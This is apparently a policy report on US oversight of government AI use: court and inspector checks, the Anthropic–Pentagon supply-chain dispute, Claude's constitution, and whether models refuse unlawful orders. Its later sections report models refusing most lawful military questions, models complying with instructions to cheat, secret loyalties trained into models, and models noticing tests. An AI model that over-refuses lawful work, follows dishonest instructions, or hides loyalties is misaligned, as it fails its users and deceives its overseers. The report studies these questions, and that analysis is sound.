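Courts can act faster than Congress once somebody brings a suitable case. In April 2026 the Justice Department declared that presidents no longer had to preserve White House records, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which sued. On May 20 Judge John Bates ordered presidential advisers, the National Security Council and DOGE to comply with the Presidential Records Act, as American Oversight's *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports. The act would also cover some logs of a president's AI adviser. Another judge took about four weeks to block Trump's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

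In both cases the plaintiffs knew what the government had done. People under secret surveillance usually don't, and a court will hear them only if they can show a specific injury, a requirement called standing. In February 2013 the Supreme Court voted five to four to reject a challenge to section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who sued could not show that the government was about to intercept their messages. Edward Snowden's first disclosures came a little over three months later. Someone whose messages an AI model has read will have just as much trouble proving it.

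Even plaintiffs who get past standing may lose because the evidence is secret. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued in 2015 over the NSA's copying of internet traffic. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021 because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets. AI could make secret evidence less useful even to a judge who is allowed to see it. Rozenshtein uses law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" to describe an AI system that nobody can fully explain, used by an agency that outsiders cannot inspect.

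Judges also tend to defer to presidents who invoke national security, though not always. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills. The owners knew exactly what he had taken, which helped them challenge him in court. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 55 days after the seizure, and he returned the mills.

Criminal defendants are better placed than most people under surveillance to challenge it, because prosecutors have to disclose some of their evidence. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident arrested in 2011 on terrorism charges, learned only after pleading guilty that the case drew on evidence collected under section 702. In December 2024, 13 years after the arrest, a judge ruled that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before searching the collected data for Hasbajrami's messages, but let the evidence stand because the agents had acted in good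 faith.

The surveillance court reviews the section 702 program in advance, but it mostly hears only from the government. In a 2022 opinion, it said FBI staff had wrongly searched the data more than 278,000 times, including for people arrested at the 2020 racial justice protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI has since tightened its rules. The court relied on Justice Department reviewers, who are themselves part of the executive, to find and report these searches.

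Courts also struggle to undo a transfer of data. According to the EFF, Judge Denise Cote found in June 2025 that the government's personnel office had broken the Privacy Act by giving DOGE its records on tens of millions of people. By then DOGE had been using government records for months. The plaintiffs asked the court to have everything DOGE had received deleted, but a judge can hardly verify that no copy remains. Three days before Cote's decision, the Supreme Court had let DOGE see Social Security records while a separate case continued.

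An order that protects only the plaintiffs may leave an automated programme running against everyone else. In June 2025, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges generally may not block a policy for people who are not part of the case. Lawyers can still bring a class action on behalf of a large group, but this adds a step when time is short.

### Inspectors and the privacy board

Inspectors general work inside agencies and may read most agency records without suing. They can publish findings and refer crimes to prosecutors, but they cannot order an agency to stop what it is doing. The defense secretary may block an investigation on national security grounds but must tell Congress. Inspectors' reports can also come very late. Their public account of Stellar Wind, which Congress had demanded, appeared almost eight years after the programme began.

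The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. Trump gave neither before dismissing inspectors general in January 2025. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again. The requirement can therefore delay a dismissal by about a month, and the reasons may embarrass the president.

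The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and access to classified files. Trump removed all but one of its members, leaving too few to act as a board. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour in May 2025, writing that a president with the power to remove members this way would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. In July the federal appeals court in Washington suspended the ruling (D.C. Circuit, 2025). LeBlanc warned in a discussion published by Just Security that weak oversight could expose Americans to surveillance overreach.

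The appeals court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The Supreme Court's decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect members of independent commissions from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that this protection is probably gone for commissions that file lawsuits, issue binding rules or judge cases. The privacy board does none of these things, so LeBlanc and Felten can argue that its members are still protected. But they must also show that Congress restricted their removal in the first place, and the statute creating the board does not expressly do so.

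Inspectors can see agency files but can be removed by the president. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies, is better protected because it belongs to Congress and a president cannot dismiss its head alone, but it has often had trouble getting information from intelligence agencies. Congress therefore has to choose between access to information and protection from the president.

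### The rules on government AI

In the United States, the executive wrote most of the rules specific to AI and can change them. The statutes that matter most are older and concern searches, records and troops.

| Rule | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Bans unreasonable searches, usually by requiring a warrant | Courts, by reinterpreting it |
| Section 702 (expired in June 2026) | Allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad, with limits on searches for Americans | Congress |
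| Privacy Act (1974) | Restricts the records agencies keep on Americans and share | Congress |
| Posse Comitatus Act (1878) | Bans the use of federal troops to enforce the law, with exceptions | Congress |
| Insurrection Act | Lets the president use troops against serious unrest | Congress |
| Defense Department Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Requires senior review of many autonomous weapons | The Defense Department, which must notify Congress |
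| National security memorandum on AI (2024) | Bans some uses of AI by the military and intelligence agencies | The president alone |
| White House budget office memo on AI (2025) | Requires tests and human oversight for high-impact civilian uses | The White House alone |
| Defence authorisation acts | Require reports and notices about autonomous weapons | Congress |

The largest gap in the surveillance rules concerns data that the government buys. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. Agencies argue that buying similar records from a data broker is not a search, because anyone with the money can buy them. The House passed a bill in April 2024 to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

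The Privacy Act bars agencies from keeping records on how Americans exercise their rights to speech, religion and assembly. It exempts records relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity, and ICE describes its work on protesters in roughly those terms. The rules accompanying the 2024 memorandum went further in one respect by banning the use of AI to track people solely for exercising such rights. But these rules came from President Biden, and any later president can withdraw them. In January 2025 Trump revoked the order under which Biden had commissioned the memorandum, and told officials to review everything done under that order.

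Software can also fall outside definitions written for human analysts. Section 702 restricted "queries", which it defined as the use of search terms to retrieve communications. If a model reads an entire collection and reports whatever seems suspicious, a government lawyer could argue that nobody has made a query. If a renewed section 702 required a warrant for queries, it would need a wider definition to cover this use of a model.

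The rules on using troops give the president wide discretion. The Posse Comitatus Act does not cover civilian forces such as ICE, or National Guard troops under a governor's command. Under the Insurrection Act, the president may suppress unrest with troops or "any other means", which could presumably include drones. An 1827 Supreme Court decision suggests that the president alone judges whether the emergency exists.

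Courts have lately been more willing to intervene when a president deploys troops under weaker authority than the Insurrection Act, which Trump did not invoke in Los Angeles or Chicago. In September 2025, almost three months after troops arrived in Los Angeles, a judge ruled that they had broken the Posse Comitatus Act, though an appeals court suspended the order. That December the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Chicago against the governor's wishes.

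Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress requires the Pentagon to tell lawmakers within 30 days if it changes the directive, and the authorisation act signed in December 2025 also requires notice of waivers. These provisions would let Congress know that the limits had changed, but they do not stop the Pentagon from changing them.

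### The executive's hold over frontier models

In 2026 the executive also gained influence over which AI models anyone else could use. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after Anthropic had built Mythos, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. The order calls for a voluntary framework under which the government gets access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. "Trusted partners" also get early access. The order states explicitly that it does not create a licensing requirement.

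On June 12 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a group that monitors abuses of executive power. The department relied on export controls, which it had never used in this way. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Ninety minutes is too short for any court to review the directive, and the department lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after issuing it and a week after a customer sued.

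At the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners on June 26. It received approval for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that no company could treat such a request as voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic. Another Just Security essay argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit scheme without a statute, and that courts would have blocked one immediately. But when a company agrees to a request, there is no mandate for a court to block.

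A government may have good reasons to delay a model that can break into computer systems. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done the same, and objects mainly to the secrecy. Semafor reported that the administration finished the framework around the start of August and told a handful of companies that it would not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be or whether foreign governments could qualify. Officials had also told the Commerce Department's AI testing unit to stop publishing its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo, so outsiders lost another source of information.

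The usual ways of getting documents have been slow. Protect Democracy sent four narrow requests under the Freedom of Information Act. After three weeks it had received no records, so on September 1 it asked a judge to order their release. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that the agencies involved cannot claim executive privilege and that final decisions like this one are "textbook public records". In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

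Early access could become what Forethought calls exclusive access. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who makes the Republican Party, but not the Democratic Party, a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. A 30-day lead may give partners little advantage when successive models are similar, but it would matter more if one model were a large advance on the last. Without the list of partners, Congress could not tell whether a president had abused the arrangement.

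### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, as CBS News' *What Trump's final 2 years in office will look like* reports, and can subpoena records and witnesses once they take control in January 2027. But Trump will probably sign little major legislation from the new Congress, according to NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026). The framework for frontier models is an obvious subject for a hearing. But if the administration resists a subpoena for as long as it resisted the one to McGahn, Congress might not get an answer until Trump is leaving office. Companies that have seen the framework would probably respond faster, since they cannot claim executive privilege.

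The Senate's power over appointments works more quickly, because the Senate can block an appointment by not acting. Senior officers need its consent for promotion, so a majority can refuse a general it considers a loyalist. In 2023 a single senator, Tommy Tuberville, held up more than 400 military promotions for months in a dispute over abortion policy. This power can damage the armed forces as well as protect them, and presidents can often bypass it temporarily by using acting officials.

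The new majority may have the most influence over section 702, because the administration needs its votes. Some lawmakers want to settle the matter before the new majority takes office in January, and a renewal in December would remove that leverage. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defence authorisation bill. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act in the old Congress, because he expects "a very different 702" from the new one. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long demanded a warrant requirement, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

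Himes's position also shows that a president's opponents do not always oppose the president's powers. He considers the surveillance valuable, and members of his party may expect to control it after 2028.

### Spyware in Poland

Poland shows how outside bodies performed when a government used powerful software against an opponent. In 2017 the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau bought Pegasus, Israeli spyware that can take over a phone and copy everything on it. The national audit office noticed the purchase first. In 2018 its auditors found that 25 million zloty (about $7 million) had gone to the bureau from a justice ministry fund for crime victims, but they did not know whose phones the bureau was searching.

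Pegasus spyware broke into the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main Polish opposition party's campaign for the 2019 parliamentary election, 33 times that year. State television broadcast doctored versions of messages taken from the phone, and the governing Law and Justice party won. The public learned of the hacking in December 2021, when Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found evidence of it. Judges had approved surveillance requests without being told the agencies would use Pegasus.

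The opposition controlled the Senate, Poland's upper house, and opened an inquiry in January 2022, but the Senate could not compel witnesses to appear. The lower house could, but its governing majority declined to investigate. After Law and Justice lost power in December 2023, the lower house set up its own commission. In April 2024 the new prosecutor general reported that the agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Many of them may have been legitimate suspects. That September the Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges the previous majority had chosen, ruled the commission unconstitutional. The commission carried on, but some witnesses cited the ruling and did not appear.

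It took two years for anyone outside the government to identify Brejza as a target, and more than four for the state to say how many people it had hacked. The discovery came from traces that spyware leaves on a victim's phone. A model that reads messages in a government database leaves no such traces, so a group like Citizen Lab would have nothing to examine, and only the government's own logs would show what had happened.

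### Proposals for governments

Forethought suggests that governments buy AI from several suppliers. This protects against a secret loyalty hidden in one company's model, but its effect on refusal depends on how the models are used. Suppose each of three models has an independent 50% chance of refusing an unlawful order. If the order needs all three, the chance that at least one blocks it is

1 − 0.5^3 ≈ 88%

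When any one of three companies' AI models can carry out an order, the order fails only if all three refuse. If each has a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all three refuse is 0.5^3, or about 13%. A government that wants several suppliers to work as a check therefore has to give them separate parts of the same task, or have one company's model review another's work. In practice, refusals would probably not be independent, because companies train their models in similar ways.

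Forethought also proposes that no single person should control enough autonomous force to stage a coup. This is difficult in the United States because the president commands all the armed forces. Dividing the robots among several generals would achieve little if the generals and the robots all obeyed the president. Congress could limit how many such systems it pays for, though the limit would have to be below the 10% of forces that Davidson thinks might be enough for a coup. It could also require a second official's consent before the military uses them at home. Governors' command of the National Guard is an existing example of divided control. A president might argue that the consent rule interferes with the commander-in-chief's powers, and the courts would have to decide.

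Rozenshtein recommends restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until lawmakers closed it in 1995. The office would help people in Rockefeller's position only if its staff had clearance to see the programmes. He concedes that Congress and the courts might defer to the president even if they understood AI well. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could send committees automatic reports on its use, or whether one AI system could audit another without revealing secrets. Automatic reports would have exposed the NSA's watch lists within weeks, provided the agency could not have switched the reports off.

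Rozenshtein also considers requiring Congress to authorise powerful AI systems before the executive uses them, and ending emergency declarations after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renews them. Under either rule the president would need votes in Congress, as with section 702. But both would have to become law, and presidents rarely sign limits on themselves. A president might accept limits that begin with the next administration, or that are attached to money the executive badly needs.

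The most ambitious proposal is to legally require that government AI be built to follow the law. The main difficulty is deciding whose reading of the law counts. Under Trump's 2025 order, only the president and the attorney general can give authoritative interpretations for the executive branch, so a system that followed the executive's reading of the law would follow theirs. Congress could begin with a narrower duty to obey court orders, a possibility that O'Keefe and colleagues also raise. If a judge blocked a surveillance programme, the software would stop, and an auditor could check this in the logs. This would not help with an order from the executive that no court had yet reviewed, and a president could still try to replace the software with a version without the restriction. Making that replacement a crime would at least give engineers a clear legal reason to refuse.

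## Whether AI companies and AI systems can refuse

Companies that build AI models can limit the government's use of them without the president's agreement, which Congress can seldom do. They can decline to sell, write limits into a contract, or train a model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic has relied on both contracts and training, and its 2026 lawsuits against the Pentagon show how far each constrained the government.

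### Two limits and a deadline

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and that July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what went wrong is Judge Rita Lin's ruling of August 27, 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* in the Northern District of California.

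Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for, and that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control.

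On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. The clause lets the government use a model for anything it considers legal, even if the supplier's own rules forbid it. Under Trump's 2025 order on legal interpretation, the president and the attorney general decide what counts as legal until a court disagrees.

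Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that Hegseth was threatening to label the company a danger while also treating it as essential to national security.

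Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Some agencies complied the same day. But on March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

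### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that define the term differently, and the company had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
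| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit (No. 26-1049) |
| Outcome | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She read section 3252 as a law about covert acts such as planting malicious code, and held that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms. The government had dropped its most alarming allegation, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin found no evidence of such a plan, and noted that the Pentagon tests each version before using it.

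Hegseth had also skipped steps the law requires. He never explained why milder measures would not work. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. In the four-page memo, Michael had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

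Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive and that a supplier can "manipulate" a product by training it to refuse tasks. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had said that it has no remote switch, but Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI that stays "trapped in amber".

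The two courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same timeline. Lin noted that the Pentagon had tolerated the limits for two years and punished Anthropic the day after Amodei criticised it in public. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and still won a large contract, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected an essential term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Amodei's final refusal and his public criticism came in the same statement, so the timing alone can't show which of them the government was punishing. Lin had stronger evidence in Michael's memo, in which he complained directly about the publicity.

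Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberate subversion and deceit. Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials support the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's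 Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 act stands.

### Limits that existed only on paper

Lin found, and the government did not dispute, that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of its model were purely contractual, though Hegseth had accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov has a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene. Once a version is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down.

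A contractual limit can still work if the Pentagon's lawyers and managers take it seriously, but those are the kind of officials a loyalty purge removes. If officials ignore the limit, the supplier can sue or withhold the next version only after it finds out.

Anthropic might learn how Claude is used by asking a contractor, but asking carries a risk. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Amodei then assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and nothing in the record suggests the company tried to stop it. Michael still cited the question as a reason for distrust, so other suppliers may decide it is safer not to ask.

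The telegraph companies in Project SHAMROCK could have ended the programme on any day by refusing to hand over telegrams. An AI company that has delivered a working model has less power, because the executive can keep using the model without the company's daily cooperation.

A supplier's refusal has its main effect during contract negotiations, before anyone has given a suspicious order. Anthropic's refusal turned a clause in a January memo into a public dispute, with emails and sworn declarations that Congress and other companies can now read, though it did not stop the Pentagon from doing anything in particular.

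### What other suppliers signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The excerpts it published allow use for all lawful purposes but bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, though OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban also covers commercially purchased data, which addresses the largest gap in the surveillance statutes for at least this one supplier.

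OpenAI also said it would run the model only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI can see and block more than Anthropic could. But in a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the safety layer in the deal "safety theater". Outsiders would need the full contract and some record of what the safety systems have blocked to tell whether the arrangements work as described.

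Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before the deadline. Google reportedly signed a similar agreement in April that included wording against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors "have never raised" such concerns, and by spring he could choose among several vendors.

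### The soldier in Claude's constitution

A model that refuses on its own could act as a check even where its maker cannot see how it is being used. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values and conduct the company tries to train into the model. Like Forethought, Anthropic worries that AI could replace the people whose cooperation illegitimate seizures of power have needed. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

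Claude's constitution gives it some questions for judging whether a use of power is legitimate: did the people gain that power through a fair process, can courts, elections or a free press still hold them to account, and are they acting openly? Claude is supposed to support checks and balances even when the law does not require them. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions. In smaller cases, Claude has to use its judgment.

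Claude has fewer ways to resist than a soldier or civil servant. It may object openly and decline to take part, but it should not deceive the people it works for, sabotage a task, or resist retraining or shutdown. For now, Anthropic also wants it not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. These restrictions make sense while nobody can verify a model's judgment, since a model that wrongly believed it had discovered a coup could do great harm. But they also mean that the person who gave the order may be the only one who knows Claude refused, whereas an official who refused could still testify to a committee.

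Anthropic's constitution applies to its mainline, general-access models. Anthropic says in it that some models trained for specialised uses do not fully fit the constitution. It does not name them, but Claude Gov is an obvious candidate, since Anthropic built it for national security customers and advertised that it refuses less often when handling classified material. The passage about the soldier may therefore not fully apply to the models that soldiers use.

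OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a short set of principles in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In versions published since autumn 2025, OpenAI says its models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, and that it will not allow people to use them to erode participation in civic life. These principles cover all deployments, with no exception like Anthropic's. However, they are mainly promises about what OpenAI will permit, and they give the model much less guidance on recognising an illegitimate order from a government.

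The D.C. Circuit's ruling creates a difficulty for both companies, because a refusal has to work in practice to restrain the government much, and under the ruling a refusal that works may count as a supply chain risk. The majority cited the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, including its constitution, as part of the reason the Pentagon could exclude it.

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose a standard that relies less on a company's values. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Unlike an agent with singular loyalty, such an agent would be loyal to the person it works for but would refuse to break those laws on that person's behalf. Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly,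 whereas earlier scholars imagined translating a few rules into computer code.

The standard is more democratic than a company's constitution because elected legislators wrote most of the laws. But it would not stop an executive from misusing emergency powers that a statute grants, whereas Anthropic's broader test of legitimacy might.

Some orders would be hard for any such system to judge because the law may be in dispute, as it was for the drone operator ordered to fire on a boat that allegedly carried drugs. If the system refuses whenever a respectable lawyer has doubts, it will block many orders that courts would later uphold. If it refuses only when no lawyer could defend the order, a leader can get past it by finding one lawyer, like John Yoo, who will.

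When unlawful orders are rare, even a low rate of mistaken refusals can make most of an AI system's refusals wrong. Suppose officials give a system 1,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful, and it refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 5% of the lawful ones. It will refuse 9 unlawful orders and about 50 lawful ones, so roughly 85% of its refusals will be wrong. Commanders would soon demand a way to override it. If the system refused only one lawful order in 1,000, about 90% of its refusals would be right. The need to avoid mistaken refusals is a good reason to begin with manifestly unlawful orders, as military law does, and to send doubtful cases to a person.

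Missing context is probably a bigger obstacle to refusal. A model asked to match licence plates to names cannot determine whether the plates come from a kidnapping case or a protest. A leader can divide an unlawful project into tasks that each look routine, and the model may receive only one of them. The operator can also lie about the purpose. Access to court records and the rest of the case file would help the model identify unlawful requests, but it would also make the model more useful for surveillance.

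The hardest case is a government legal opinion that approves the order. Human officials usually defer to such opinions, and a model trained to respect lawful authority might do the same. The system could instead estimate what an independent court would decide. That would have helped with Yoo's early memos on Stellar Wind, which left out a relevant section of the surveillance law. But it would also let software overrule the Justice Department, possibly on a question no judge had considered. As a workable compromise, the system might treat an opinion as strong evidence that the order is lawful, check it for omissions, and still refuse a short list of acts that no opinion can make lawful, such as killing shipwrecked survivors or defying a court order.

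### Tests of whether models refuse

Researchers have published few tests that bear directly on unlawful government orders. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested eight leading models with prompts that explicitly violated the laws of war. Most of the models refused most of the requests, but some explained why more clearly than others. The models were more likely to comply when the prompts used technical language or asked for computer code. Real orders are more likely to take that form than to ask openly for a war crime.

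Pandey and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of political abuses in *SocialHarmBench*, which contains 585 prompts on subjects including propaganda, political manipulation and surveillance. One open model, Mistral-7B, produced harmful answers 97% to 98% of the time in its worst categories. The model is small and old, so the result is weak evidence about the best current models, but it does show that a government that wants a compliant model for simple tasks can already download one.

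In another experiment, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants instructed either a human or a language model to report die rolls or income for money. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the models were far more likely than the people to comply. Cheating on these tasks is very different from helping with a coup, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will refuse wherever a person would.

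For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), the company EdgeRunner AI tested 31 public models and three military ones. Army and special forces veterans wrote the test questions, which were ones a soldier might legitimately ask. One model refused 98.2% of them, the highest rate in the test. A model can evidently refuse lawful requests and still comply with unlawful ones, because models often react more to violent words than to whether a request is lawful.

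All these tests rely on short exchanges or simple games, and most of the models are now out of date. A more useful test would place a current model in a simulated agency, with files, colleagues and a series of orders that gradually become unlawful. Researchers could add a legal opinion to half the trials and measure how much it changes the refusal rate, much as the Human Security Lab did when it reminded some soldiers of the law. They would also have to check whether the model had detected that it was being tested.

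### A private veto

The most serious objection to letting AI companies refuse is that nobody elected Anthropic. After Lin's ruling, Thayer (2026) accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. The democratic objection is stronger against companies than against officials who resist, because Congress gives some officials the authority to object and has given AI companies none.

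A company that refuses to sell has no veto if the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and anyone at the Pentagon could read the two limits in the contract. But Michael said in a sworn declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. If his account is right, the proposal would have given the company a say over individual operations, which is much harder to defend than a fixed limit known in advance.

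The objection is stronger if one company's model is far ahead of the rest, since its terms would amount to national policy. It also applies to training, because a company that can teach a model to refuse illegitimate orders can also teach it the company's own politics or a secret loyalty. Both problems are smaller if the refusals follow published rules that track existing law and outsiders can test them.

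### Soldiers who depend on the model

Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. A soldier who relies on a model to translate a radio message or plan a route out of an ambush could die if it refuses a request because it contains the word "kill". The EdgeRunner results suggest this is a realistic worry with ordinary commercial models.

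There is little evidence that Claude Gov refused government requests. The incident that the government cited most often in the California case involved the commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin found that, apart from the negotiations over the limits, the company had received only positive feedback from its government customers.

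A model's refusal is also less dangerous while staff are planning an operation, when it leads only to an argument, than halfway through, when it may get people killed. Developers could train models to raise legal objections early, tell the user plainly when they are refusing, and hand the task to a person. They could also exempt purely defensive functions from refusal. These measures would not help with an unlawful order that arrives in the middle of a battle, when the human soldier would still have to decide whether to obey.

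Anthropic justified its limit on autonomous weapons partly on safety grounds, saying the technology was too unreliable. A weapon that misidentifies its target endangers the troops near it, even if no one has given an unlawful order.

### Replacement and retraining

A leader who meets a refusal can switch to another model, as the Pentagon did. It gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so replacing a supplier takes much longer than it took to replace Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. A court could act in that time, but the delay won't matter much if the leader plans ahead.

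A refusal can still influence the companies that remain. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, and OpenAI strengthened its contract after public criticism. The designation influences them as well because, in Feaver's terms, it raised the expected punishment for disobedience for every supplier. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the technology trade association CCIA, describes the ruling as a source of uncertainty for contractors in general.

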